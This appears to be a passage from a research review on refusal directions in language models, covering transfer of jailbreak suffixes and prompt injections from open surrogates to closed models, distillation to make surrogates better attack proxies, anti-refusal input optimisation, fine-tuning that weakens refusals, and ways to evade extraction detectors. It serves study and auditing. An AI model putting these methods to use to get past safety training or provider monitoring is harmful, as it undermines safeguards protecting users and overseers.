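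| Model and training | Cosine with original direction | Compliance with harmful requests | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 1.00 | 52% | 42% |
| Tasks only | 0.74 | 70% | None |
| Tasks and safety examples | 0.72 | 1% | 19% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 1.00 | 6% | 69% |
| Tasks only | 0.89 | 38% | 65% |
| Tasks and safety examples | 0.83 | 1% | 6% |

In Mistral, the refusal direction turned by almost the same angle whether the model became more compliant or nearly stopped complying, so the cosine between the old and new directions is a poor measure of how behaviour changed. After safety training, Llama refused nearly everything harmful, but its refusal direction had almost no control over those refusals. An outsider who knows that a company added its own safety training to a public model therefore can't assume that the base model's refusal direction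 still controls refusals.

Evidence from other experiments is also mixed. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction drifts during instruction tuning. It shifts most early in training, and the drift is strong in the layers nearest the output. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) collected refusal directions at several stages of a special safety-training method. When added to the finished model, four to six of these directions per model still cut compliance with harmless requests below 80%, but only two or three cut it below 10%.

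Differences between a pretrained model and its chat version also matter. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) notes that pretrained models already refuse some harmful requests, and that a refusal direction from the chat version also works in the pretrained one. For mathematical reasoning, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that steering vectors trained on chat versions gave pretrained models 28% to 38% of the improvement that the pretrained models got from their own vectors. Safety vectors may behave differently, but evidently vectors don't always transfer fully, even between closely related models.

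### Predicting refusals from part of a model

If a model's early layers determine whether it refuses, a surrogate may need to match only those layers. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) tested how early refusal can be predicted in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept the first part of each model, recorded its activation at the last token of the prompt, and trained a linear classifier to predict whether the full model would refuse. The labels came from the model's actual replies, including its mistakes.

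Each classifier's F1 score combines the share of its predicted refusals that were real with the share of real refusals it caught. With about 20% of the layers, the best classifiers for all five models scored above 0.8 on prompts from the dataset used in training. They needed more layers on a different dataset. For the first-generation Gemma model, a score of 0.9 took about 20% of the layers on prompts from the first dataset and about half on prompts from the second.

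An F1 of 0.8 is easy to reach here. On one dataset, Llama 2 refused 707 of 1,000 prompts, so a classifier that always predicted refusal would score 2 × 0.707/(1 + 0.707) ≈ 0.83. On the other dataset, human labels of which prompts were unsafe predicted the five models' refusals with F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.97. Much of what the early layers provide could therefore be general information about which prompts look dangerous, which any competent open model would also have. The harmless prompts that a particular model refuses are more revealing. On the first dataset, Llama 2 refused 208 of 500 harmless prompts, while the first Gemma refused 19.

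The method needs the target's weights, but an outsider could adapt it to a closed product whose base model is known by training a classifier on the base model's activations to predict the product's observed refusals. If the classifier predicted refusals on new datasets better than human labels of harm did, that would be evidence that the base model still carries information specific to the product's behaviour, though it would not show that the product uses that information in the same way.

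### Validating a surrogate for a claim about refusal

Chlenski and colleagues recommend testing a surrogate on the same behaviour, and at the same level of explanation, as the claim it will support. To support the claim that a closed model refuses the same requests as an open one, an auditor only has to compare their refusals. The auditor should compare harmful, harmless and borderline requests separately, so that agreement on obvious cases doesn't dominate, and should exclude blocks by separate content filters.

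Testing a claim about why the closed model refuses requires an intervention. The auditor could remove or reword the same phrase in both models' prompts and check whether refusals change by similar amounts. With text access alone, this takes many queries. If a model refuses about half the time, a change in wording would have to shift the refusal rate by about 14 percentage points to be distinguishable from sampling noise with 100 replies to each version.

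Where an API still returns log-probabilities, they would reveal smaller effects, but missing values can distort the comparison. Even with only two permitted answers, one was missing from GPT-4.1's top 19 tokens often enough to affect 15% of the BoolQ deletions. Filling these gaps with extreme values instead of leaving them out lowered the median open-to-closed attribution fidelity from 0.40 to 0.17. Refusal words would be missing much more often on requests that a model readily answers.

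The comparison also needs baselines, such as shuffled data and a simple word-matching rule, and its results go out of date. Attributions from back-to-back runs of GPT-4o correlated at 0.95, while those from runs about two months apart correlated at 0.89. Gemini's results were identical within each set of repeats but correlated at only 0.93 with the earlier run, so Google had probably changed the served model or its software in between.

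Comparing replies cannot settle whether a closed model represents a request as harmful, but researchers can use open models to test how well this can be inferred from behaviour and a surrogate. They would treat one open model as closed, predict its harmfulness readings, and then measure those readings directly. If models that behave alike have different readings, the same inference about a closed model has little support.

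When a product's base model is known, the rehearsal could use many copies of that base, fine-tuned in ways that resemble the company's own methods. Cao and colleagues have already used copies trained with short supervised runs, but not copies trained with the long reinforcement learning behind products like Composer.

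## Text attacks that transfer, and imitating the target to improve them

An outsider can also search for text that stops an open surrogate model from refusing, then send the same text to the closed target. This requires no vector from the target, because the target's own layers turn the text into activations in its own coordinates. That is why input changes transferred perfectly between Gupta and colleagues' twin networks while steering vectors did not. But real models differ in more than their coordinates, so text that stops one from refusing may have no effect on another.

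### From image classifiers to chatbots

Researchers first studied this kind of transfer in image classifiers, where small changes to the pixels can make a network mislabel a picture. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many such changes two networks have in common. For two simple networks that recognised handwritten digits, an average of about 44 mutually perpendicular changes per image fooled the first network, and about 25 of these also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, a more common design for images, the averages were 15 and 2.

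The attacks transferred because the models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where a classifier's answer flips, were close together. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the images, so a change that moved an image well past one boundary usually crossed the other too. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions on the data, shifting an input along the difference between the two class averages fools any accurate linear classifier. Refusal directions are found with a similar difference of averages, but this one is computed from the inputs, which all models share.

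They also built a version of the digits dataset on which attacks did not transfer between linear and quadratic classifiers. This shows that two accurate models can both be easy to fool, but with different inputs.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues extended the idea to chat models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Nonsensical suffixes they optimised on open models also made closed chatbots, including ChatGPT, answer harmful requests.

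In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and studied how they transferred between prompts and between models. Suffixes that transferred tended to push activations further away from the refusal direction. Prompts that activated this direction weakly were easier to attack. Similarity in meaning between two prompts poorly predicted whether a suffix would work on both.

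Suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B also transferred better to Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's did to Llama, perhaps because Llama's safety training was harder to overcome.

### Transfer to closed models in 2025 and 2026

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Injections optimised on open models with about 4 billion parameters did not transfer to GPT-5, a closed model. A search with direct query access to GPT-5 succeeded about 5% of the time.

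Weak attacks may explain part of the failure, because the gradient-based method succeeded only 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, even with access to its weights. GPT-5 is also a generation old, and OpenAI's newer models could be harder or easier to attack this way.

Attacks in plain language can transfer better. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) developed 40 attacks on one open model and sent them unchanged to several closed ones. The attacks often worked, but on two Claude models the average success rate was only 16.2%, or 6.2% by a stricter standard of harm. Success evidently depends heavily on the target, so a single transfer rate for "closed models" would mean little.

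*APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attempts to make AI agents send unauthorised payments on 14 models. Only 83 succeeded on at least one model. Of these, 43 succeeded on exactly one model and none on more than five. Completed payments are a strict measure, though, and the agents' willingness to request such payments transferred between models much more readily.

Results from public competitions are less reassuring. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks designed for one leading model often worked on others. But the competitors attacked those models directly, so the result shows that the models share weaknesses, not that an open surrogate would have revealed them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) notes that participants in a later competition could see what worked on one model and adapt it to another, which may have inflated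 the apparent transfer.

Most of these tests examine whether agents follow a stranger's instructions, which is a different failure from answering a harmful request. A closed product's content filters can also stop an attack that would work on the model alone.

### What predicts transfer between open models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, asked whether models that represent text similarly are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They studied 380 source-target pairs drawn from 20 open chat models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their 10,329 inputs came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that applies 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every input ten times, producing about two million replies, and a judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how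 harmful and useful it was.

An input's strength was its average score over ten replies from the source model. It succeeded on the target if at least one of ten replies scored 0.5 or more. This standard is generous, since an input that draws a harmful reply one time in ten would meet it about 65% of the time. Relying on single replies would have been worse, because the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly a fifth of the prompts.

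Angell and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by running 10,000 harmless instructions through each and recording the activation at the last prompt token, 80% of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity is the number of neighbour relations the models share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Suppose a bread recipe's two nearest neighbours are a cake recipe and a soup recipe in one model, and the same cake recipe and a shopping list in the other. The models share one of three neighbours, so their similarity on that instruction is 1/3. Rotating a model's activations would not change the result.

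For each pair of models, the researchers computed an AUROC for how well an input's strength on the source predicted its success on the target, then averaged the AUROCs for the two directions of transfer. Highly similar pairs never showed weak transfer. Less similar pairs varied widely, and some transferred well. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, transfer rose more steadily with similarity.

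The evidence is weaker than 380 independent pairs would provide. Averaging transfer in both directions between each pair of models leaves 190 distinct values, all from the same 20 models, and the subset of larger models contains only six models and 15 distinct pairs. Averaging also hides cases where attacks transfer better in one direction than the other, as Ball and colleagues found, though a symmetric measure of similarity could not explain that difference anyway. The researchers used 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship would probably look somewhat weaker in a new set of models.

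#### Similarity or shared training

Whatever makes two models vulnerable to the same text may also make their activations similar. Of the 190 distinct pairs, 57 are of models from the same family. Angell and colleagues note that a family's smaller models often learn from a larger one or from the same data. Two models with the same safety training would probably have the same gaps in it, even if their similar activations had no effect.

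A jailbreak that works on nearly every model will be strong on the source model and succeed on the target even if the two have little in common. This could be why some dissimilar pairs had high scores.

### Making a surrogate resemble its target

A better test for a cause is to change the similarity and see whether transfer changes. Angell and colleagues did this by distillation, training one model to imitate another's answers. In three separate runs, Qwen-2.5 7B learned from Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B from Qwen-2.5 7B, and Qwen-2.5 14B from Gemma-2 27B. Each teacher was the target of the later attacks, and its student was the surrogate.

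The researchers trained the students on their teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the students' safety training, they added 5,120 refusals that the students had generated for harmful requests. They never sent the teachers a harmful request during distillation.

Similarity between the Gemma teacher and its student rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they went from sharing about 44 of each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours to sharing about 59. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. Distilling a Llama model into a smaller one from the same family barely changed their similarity, perhaps because the two were already about as similar as the smaller model's capacity allowed.

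Transfer also improved. Benchmark inputs that were strong on the distilled student had higher average success on the teacher than those that were strong on the original student. This held in all three pairs and at every threshold tested for a strong input. Suffixes optimised on the distilled students also worked better on the teachers than suffixes optimised on the original students.

#### How far this establishes a cause

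Imitating the teacher's harmless answers was enough to make the student a better surrogate for attacks on the teacher. Because the student kept its original pretraining and the teacher did not change, the experiment rules out the simplest version of the shared-training explanation.

It does not show that the similarity of activations was responsible. Distillation also changes a student's style and vocabulary, and probably which requests it refuses. Transfer also did not closely follow similarity during training. Angell and colleagues attribute this to measuring similarity at a single layer when transfer depends on the whole model. That is plausible, but transfer and similarity would also diverge if some other effect of distillation caused the transfer.

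The average also has a selection problem, because it covers only inputs that are strong on the student, and that set changes as the student learns. If the added refusals made the student harder to jailbreak, only the strongest inputs would remain, and those would do better against any target. Training a student on the same refusals but a different model's harmless answers would show how much of the gain is specific to the teacher.

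Every target was an open model, the largest with 27 billion parameters. An outsider could in principle collect the same kind of answers from a closed model, unless the provider noticed copying on that scale. But leading closed models are probably much larger, and their answers may depend on reasoning and system prompts hidden from the student, so a small student might not imitate them closely enough for the effect to appear.

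### Whether imitation copies directions or only behaviour

The student's refusal direction may differ from the teacher's even if imitation makes their internal representations more similar. Angell and colleagues measured similarity on harmless instructions, using a measure that ignores each model's coordinate system. Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B have hidden states of different widths, so they cannot share a refusal vector.

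The best evidence that a student can acquire a teacher's internal direction comes from *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Cloud, Le and colleagues fine-tuned a student on number sequences written by a teacher model that preferred owls. The student came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared mainly when student and teacher started from the same base model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a single direction. A system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. Students also learned random steering vectors.

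A steering vector reliably helped a model predict text that the same model had written under a similar influence, but this did not carry over between models. Vectors from OLMo-3 7B made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This is expected from the argument about coordinates. Adding a vector changes a model's choice of numbers in ways that depend on its weights, so there is no reason to expect a corresponding vector to make the same choices more likely in a student with different weights.

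#### A fragile effect

Sharing a base model isn't always enough for subliminal learning to occur. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it trains a small add-on to the weights, and only for some sizes of the add-on. The effect also depended on context. In one setting, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

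Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning, although the student models still picked up some trace of the steering vector. Cloud and colleagues got strong results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so it's hard to say why.

#### Recovering a known vector from outputs

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, came closest to recovering a direction's coordinates from outputs. They added a known vector to Qwen2.5-7B and to Gemma-2-9B to make each favour an animal, then used these steered models as teachers to generate number sequences. Each student was an unmodified copy of the same model with frozen weights, and they trained only a vector added at the same layers. Training the student to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities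 recovered the original vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, but training on only the sampled tokens fell well short even with tens of thousands.

To see why, split the vector into components along different directions, and let λ measure how strongly a small movement along one direction changes the next-token probabilities. After k training steps of size η, a student with the full probabilities has recovered the fraction

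1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

of that component. Components with a small λ take longer, but the student eventually recovers them too. Sampled tokens add random noise, and longer training amplifies it. With N tokens, the variance of the estimate approaches

1/(Nλ)

so a component with a hundredth of the sensitivity needs a hundred times as much text for the same precision. With 500 sequences from Qwen, the student's error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose. With 8,000 sequences, it kept falling for 880 steps.

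This makes it harder to learn about refusal from harmless text. The measure λ gives little weight to improbable tokens, so a vector that mainly changes the tiny chance of a refusal would have a small λ, and recovering it would take a great deal of text.

The experiment also avoids the problem of unknown coordinates, because Chen and colleagues had the teacher's weights, knew which layers to alter, and knew that nothing else had changed. An outsider would be in a similar position only if the closed product were a public model plus a single steering vector. Even then, the error would be substantial if the outsider had only sampled text.

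#### Imitation across model families

Behaviour can pass between models with different bases. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B as teachers, one to put human safety ahead of a conflicting operational goal and the other to do the opposite. They then trained students from other model families on each teacher's correct answers to the same reasoning and knowledge questions. A Granite student avoided harm in 52% of test scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28% after learning from the other. A Qwen2.5 student did so in 59% and 31%. Effects from a second pair of teachers, based on a Mistral model, were weaker and less consistent.

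The difference persisted when another model paraphrased the answers before training, so the answers' influence on the students did not depend entirely on the teacher's exact words. Tang and Yen measured the students' choices, not their activations, so the students may have reached those choices through different internal computations from the teacher's.

The students showed no consistent difference on benchmarks of harmful requests. This is weak evidence about whether refusal can transfer, because the two Qwen3 teachers refused such requests at nearly the same rate.

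*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared a closed teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an open 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on its outputs. The student used the teacher's whole range of actions, but this too is evidence only about behaviour.

Studies of distilled models have found substantial internal differences from the teacher models they were trained to imitate. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a smaller model trained to match GPT-2's output probabilities, on a task that requires continuing a series of numbers. The student relied on fewer components, combined functions that were separate in the teacher, and lacked a component that the teacher used to detect repeated items. Haskins and Adams found similar reorganisation in BERT and Llama models. A smaller student has less capacity, so these results may exaggerate the differences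 between models of equal size. But students in the bird experiment by Nielsen and colleagues also lost most of the linearly readable attributes, even though they named the birds as well as their teachers did.

An imitator of a closed model with an unknown base will therefore probably acquire much of its behaviour and arrange texts somewhat similarly, but not in the same coordinates. Researchers could test this for refusal with the students that Angell and colleagues trained. They would use a map fitted to neutral text to translate each student's refusal direction into its teacher, before and after distillation. If the translated direction steered the teacher no better after distillation, the gain in text transfer would not indicate that the student had come to encode refusal in the same way.

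### What a successful transfer reveals about the target

An attack text that works on a closed model lets an outsider control some of the model's replies, but it does not provide the coordinates of a refusal direction or a score for how harmful the model represents a request to be. It is also much less flexible than steering, because it may fail on another request and has no adjustable strength.

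A successful transfer also doesn't show how the attack worked inside the target. Chua and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while others suppress the harmfulness signal. The same text could suppress refusal in the surrogate and harmfulness in the target, and an auditor could not tell this from the replies alone. The auditor would know that the target has a weakness, but would need access to its activations to find out whether it had represented the request as harmful.

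A failed attack is just as ambiguous, because the target may process the text differently, its developer may have trained it against that particular attack, or a filter may have blocked it. A model that resists every attack found on a surrogate could still have a refusal direction much like the surrogate's.

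## Changing behaviour through an interface, and what providers restrict

An outsider may be able to estimate a refusal direction well, for example from the public model behind a closed product, but still can't add it to the product's activations. The closest substitutes in commercial APIs have been logit bias, which acts after the last layer, and fine-tuning, which can change every layer but only through training examples. Providers have restricted access to logit bias and log-probabilities, mainly to protect their weights, which has also left auditors with fewer tools.

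### Logit bias as last-layer steering

Steering the final activation z means replacing it with z + δ. The output matrix W then gives the logits

W(z + δ) = Wz + Wδ

The added term Wδ does not depend on z, so it is the same for every prompt and at every position in the reply. A user who could set a bias for each token in the vocabulary could set those biases to Wδ and get exactly the same probabilities as steering the activation would give.

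In the earlier three-token model, "Sorry", "Sure" and "The" have the vectors (1, 2), (2, −1) and (0, 1). A prompt with activation (2, 1) produces the logits 4, 3 and 1, which give "Sorry" a probability of 70.5%. Steering towards refusal with δ = (−0.2, 0.6) changes the logits by 1, −1 and 0.6 and raises the probability of "Sorry" to 92.3%. Adding logit biases of 1, −1 and 0.6 gives the same probabilities without changing the activation.

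This holds for a vector added after the model's final normalisation. If the vector is added before that step, the model rescales it along with the activation, so the shift in the logits varies between prompts.

#### Why a bias can't replace steering in the middle layers

A fixed logit bias can't match the effect of a steering vector on every prompt, because a vector added halfway through the network passes through many nonlinear layers before it affects the logits. Suppose a later layer replaces negative numbers with zero, and the steering vector lowers one of that layer's inputs by 4. The corresponding output falls by 4 on a prompt where the input was 5, but by only 1 on a prompt where the input was 1.

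Attention also carries a change in the middle layers to later token positions, so it can affect the content of the whole reply. A bias only makes certain words more or less likely. Making "Sorry" more likely does not change how the model represents the request internally, so the reply may start with an apology and then answer the request.

A user could in principle set a new bias for every token, equal to the difference between the steered and unsteered models' logits. But to calculate that difference for a closed model, the user would need to be able to steer it. The user could calculate the difference on a surrogate model instead, but then the surrogate's behaviour would determine the change.

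#### The effect of OpenAI's limits

A bias of 100, the largest that OpenAI allowed in early 2024, multiplies a token's odds by about 10⁴³, which is enough to force or ban almost any word. But users could bias only 300 tokens, or 0.3% of a vocabulary of 100,000, and Wδ usually has a nonzero entry for every token. The 300-token limit therefore ruled out exact last-layer steering but left users with crude control over individual words.

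Limiting the bias to 300 tokens did much less to prevent extraction of the output matrix. For an interface that hides log-probabilities, Carlini and colleagues calculated that the limit only about doubles the minimum number of queries an attacker needs.

### Fine-tuning services

With a fine-tuning service, the user uploads examples and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. The user can query the copy but can't see its weights. Training can change the middle layers, so it can produce effects that no logit bias could. The user doesn't need to know a refusal direction, and fine-tuning doesn't reveal one to them.

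Studies have repeatedly found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. This is sometimes unintentional, as in most of the models that Cao and colleagues trained on ordinary data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had already reported weaker refusals in a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, after training it through OpenAI's service. Fine-tuning can also strengthen refusals, as when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed safety examples into their training data. Unlike the publisher of open weights, a provider can screen the training examples and test the fine-tuned model before making it available.

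Fine-tuning is less useful for reading a direction. An auditor could train a closed model to label requests as harmful or harmless, much as one trains a probe, but fine-tuning changes the model and training a probe does not. If the fine-tuned copy labelled requests well, the auditor could not tell whether the original model already represented harmfulness in the same way or the copy had learned to from the examples.

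Outsiders often don't know which training method a service uses, although the method can affect the result. In some experiments, subliminal learning appeared with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that complete logits could help identify the method, because if LoRA changed the output matrix, the difference between the old and new matrices would have low rank. They did not develop an efficient test, and such a test would need more output data than current services return.

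### Inputs that imitate a steering vector

Text can reproduce some of the effect of a steering vector. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, Akar (2026) searched for inputs that produce nearly the same activations as a given vector. Akar tested two behaviours, answering in German and not refusing harmful requests, on open models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred in Gemma 2 2B.

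| Behaviour | With the steering vector | With an imitating input |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 90% | 87% |
| Avoids stock refusal phrases | 82% | 91% |
| Gives a harmful answer, according to a classifier | 50% | 27% |

The inputs reproduced the German vector almost fully and the anti-refusal vector only in part. They stopped the model from using refusal phrases, but many of the replies were not harmful answers. The refusal tests used only 22 requests, so the difference between 50% and 27% is five requests and could be due to chance.

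The contrast between the two behaviours is unsurprising, because anyone can get an answer in German by asking, but developers train models to resist attempts to prevent refusals.

Akar also looked for single inputs that would work on many requests. On new requests to the same model, the anti-refusal inputs produced harmful answers 30% to 60% of the time. On other models, the rate was 10% or less in seven of ten tests and never above 40%. German inputs transferred with success rates from 5% to 95% in the basic version of the method.

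Users can only enter real tokens, which is part of the difficulty. When Akar allowed arbitrary vectors in place of tokens, Gemma answered in German 97% of the time, compared with 53% for real tokens at the same steering strength. Finding either kind of input required the model's weights, so an outsider would have to search on a surrogate model and hope the result transferred.

### Countermeasures and their costs

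Providers designed most of their countermeasures to protect the output matrix or to stop competitors from copying a model. Few studies have measured whether these countermeasures also hide the refusal or harmfulness directions.

#### Removing logit bias

Removing logit bias prevents last-layer steering and blocks the cheap attacks on the output matrix. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs without it. The later NightVision attack doesn't need logit bias, but it only estimates a model's width and is very expensive.

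Restrictions on logit bias also affect ordinary users, who have used it to block unwanted words and keep replies in a required format. Some researchers have used it to imitate fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses and still stop their attack. Users would also keep some influence over how a refusal is worded.

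Partial restrictions are less effective. Forbidding users from combining logit bias with log-probabilities in one request makes the attack about ten times as expensive, which matters little when the original attack costs a few dollars. Carlini and colleagues also considered an interface that returns only the log-probability of the most likely token and allows only two bias values, 0 and −1. They could still recover logits at one query per logit, but only to about six bits of precision.

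A provider could instead limit the number of biased queries for each prompt. To stop attackers from spreading queries over several accounts, it would have to keep a shared record of what all its customers ask, which creates a privacy risk.

#### Limiting log-probabilities

Hiding log-probabilities while keeping logit bias makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the subspace of possible outputs for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $500 with log-probabilities and $16,000 without them. An attacker would need to do this only once and could publish the result, which would make later queries cheaper for everyone. Removing logit bias as well gives much stronger protection.

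Log-probabilities can make memorised training text easier to recover, which gives providers another reason to limit them. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) estimated this risk for passages from books. Extra training against verbatim copying reduced the share of extractable samples in a Llama-based model from 20% to 0.4%, and restricting the interface as well reduced it to 0.03%.

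Restricting log-probabilities hurts people who use them to measure confidence and researchers who study refusals. Hu and colleagues found evidence of toxic prompts in the probabilities of tokens so unlikely that they almost never appear in the generated text.

#### Adding noise

A provider could keep returning log-probabilities but add noise to the logits. If the noise is independent each time, an attacker can average it out by repeating a prompt. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) found that independent noise began to fail after about 40 repetitions. Using the same noise for every prompt doesn't work either, because it barely changes the dimension of the outputs.

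They therefore calculated the noise from the model's final activation and a secret key. Different prompts get different noise, but repeating a prompt gives the same noise each time, so averaging the repeated outputs doesn't remove it. The table shows results for Mistral-7B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and total variation measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the output probabilities moved.

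| Change to the logits | MMLU score | Total variation | Hides the model's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 0 | No |
| Mildest added noise | 55.3% | 0.14 | Yes |
| Most damaging added noise | 44.8% | 0.47 | Yes |
| Softplus function only | 57.8% | 0.48 | No |
| Softplus function and random noise | 56.6% | 0.50 | Yes |

The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), compresses low logits but preserves their order. An attacker can reverse it if the provider uses it alone. When Boyle and colleagues combined it with random noise, none of their attacks recovered the width, and the test score fell by little more than a point.

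That small loss understates the damage. The most likely token usually stays the same, but a total variation of 0.50 means that half the probability has moved to different tokens. The test of writing quality used a very low temperature, which nearly always selects the most likely token, so quality might drop more under ordinary sampling. An auditor would also receive log-probabilities that no longer describe the original model.

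Adding noise to the logits to hide the model's width may not hide refusal. The mildest version adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a random quarter of the logits, which gives the log-odds between two fixed tokens an error with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Each prompt gets different noise, so averaging over 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts reduces the error in the difference between the two groups to about 0.1. An outsider could still detect a moderate difference between the groups, but could not reliably classify a single prompt.

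Carlini and colleagues propose a decoy that takes less work: adding random dimensions to the final layer. This made GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768. The extra dimensions barely affect the predictions, so they would not hide refusal from someone comparing token probabilities.

Adding noise is harder when an API returns only text, because the provider would have to change the words. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that this leaves little room to alter outputs without harming their quality. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods that modify replies to make them less useful for training a copy. One hindered one attack but had little effect on two others. Another had a more consistent but modest effect.

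#### Detecting extraction in traffic

A provider can leave the interface alone and look for suspicious patterns of use. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) compared the text embeddings of 1,500 incoming queries with those of normal past queries. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

MMD² = (average similarity within the new queries) + (average similarity within the past queries) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

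A large value means the two groups differ as a whole, even if no single query looks unusual. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of normal batches and caught every batch consisting only of attack queries. It caught 94% of batches in which 10% of the queries were attacks, and 59% of batches in which 5% were.

A false-alarm rate of 0.3% could still be a burden for a large service. A provider that checks a billion queries a day in batches of 1,500 would have about 670,000 batches and 2,000 false alarms a day. An alarm doesn't identify the attacker, and the queries in a batch may come from many users. Smaller batches would narrow the search, but with 100 queries per batch, the detector caught about 1% of batches containing 5% attack queries.

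The detector also needs clean examples of normal use. When attack queries made up 5% of the reference traffic, the false alarm rate rose to 63%, and the detector missed nearly every batch with the same proportion of attack queries. An attacker could also choose queries that stand out less. In one test, this reduced detection from 84% to 70% in batches with 5% attack queries, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%.

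A later benchmark study by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, which shares two authors with this one, found a more serious weakness. The detector recognised an attack that generates its own questions and follow-ups, but largely missed one that only collects replies to questions from public datasets. Angell and colleagues used ordinary harmless instructions of this kind in the distillation experiment that made surrogates better for finding attacks, so detection based on the text of queries might miss a similar attempt on a closed model.

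Limiting the number of queries may not help much either. In the same benchmark, students trained on replies to dataset questions were about as accurate with 100 queries as with 10,000. But the students started as a capable chat model, so their accuracy may be a poor measure of how much they learned from the target.

### Secrecy and outside auditing

These restrictions also affect auditors who check a model's safety. Without log-probabilities, they have less evidence about how close a model came to refusing. If a provider adds noise, auditors can't tell how much of a result comes from the model. A long series of harmful test requests may look like an attack and lead the provider to block the auditor's account.

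Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should treat access to logits as a feature. It lets customers detect unannounced changes to a model, and it could expose a company that sells someone else's open model as its own. They think these benefits outweigh the harm, since knowing a model's width doesn't let a competitor rebuild the model or improve a rival product.

The argument is strong for the output layer, which no one has used to recover the layers beneath it. It is weaker for log-probabilities in general, because they can also help people extract memorised text or train a copy of the model. But hiding log-probabilities offers only limited protection against copying. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, student models learned more mathematical skill from the target's written solutions than from its complete logits.

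Some providers monitor activations with probes to detect misuse. They have a reason to keep the directions those probes use private, because publishing them could help attackers avoid detection.

By late 2026, some companies were giving selected evaluators internal access instead. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. The evaluators can publish their findings, but both companies can redact some information, and OpenAI can ask for publication to be delayed.

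If such access includes activations, an evaluator can compute a harmfulness direction with the same simple methods that researchers use on open models. This would provide much better evidence than log-probabilities could. But the company chooses who gets access, and other researchers can't repeat the measurements, whereas any customer can use an API that returns log-probabilities to check a published result.
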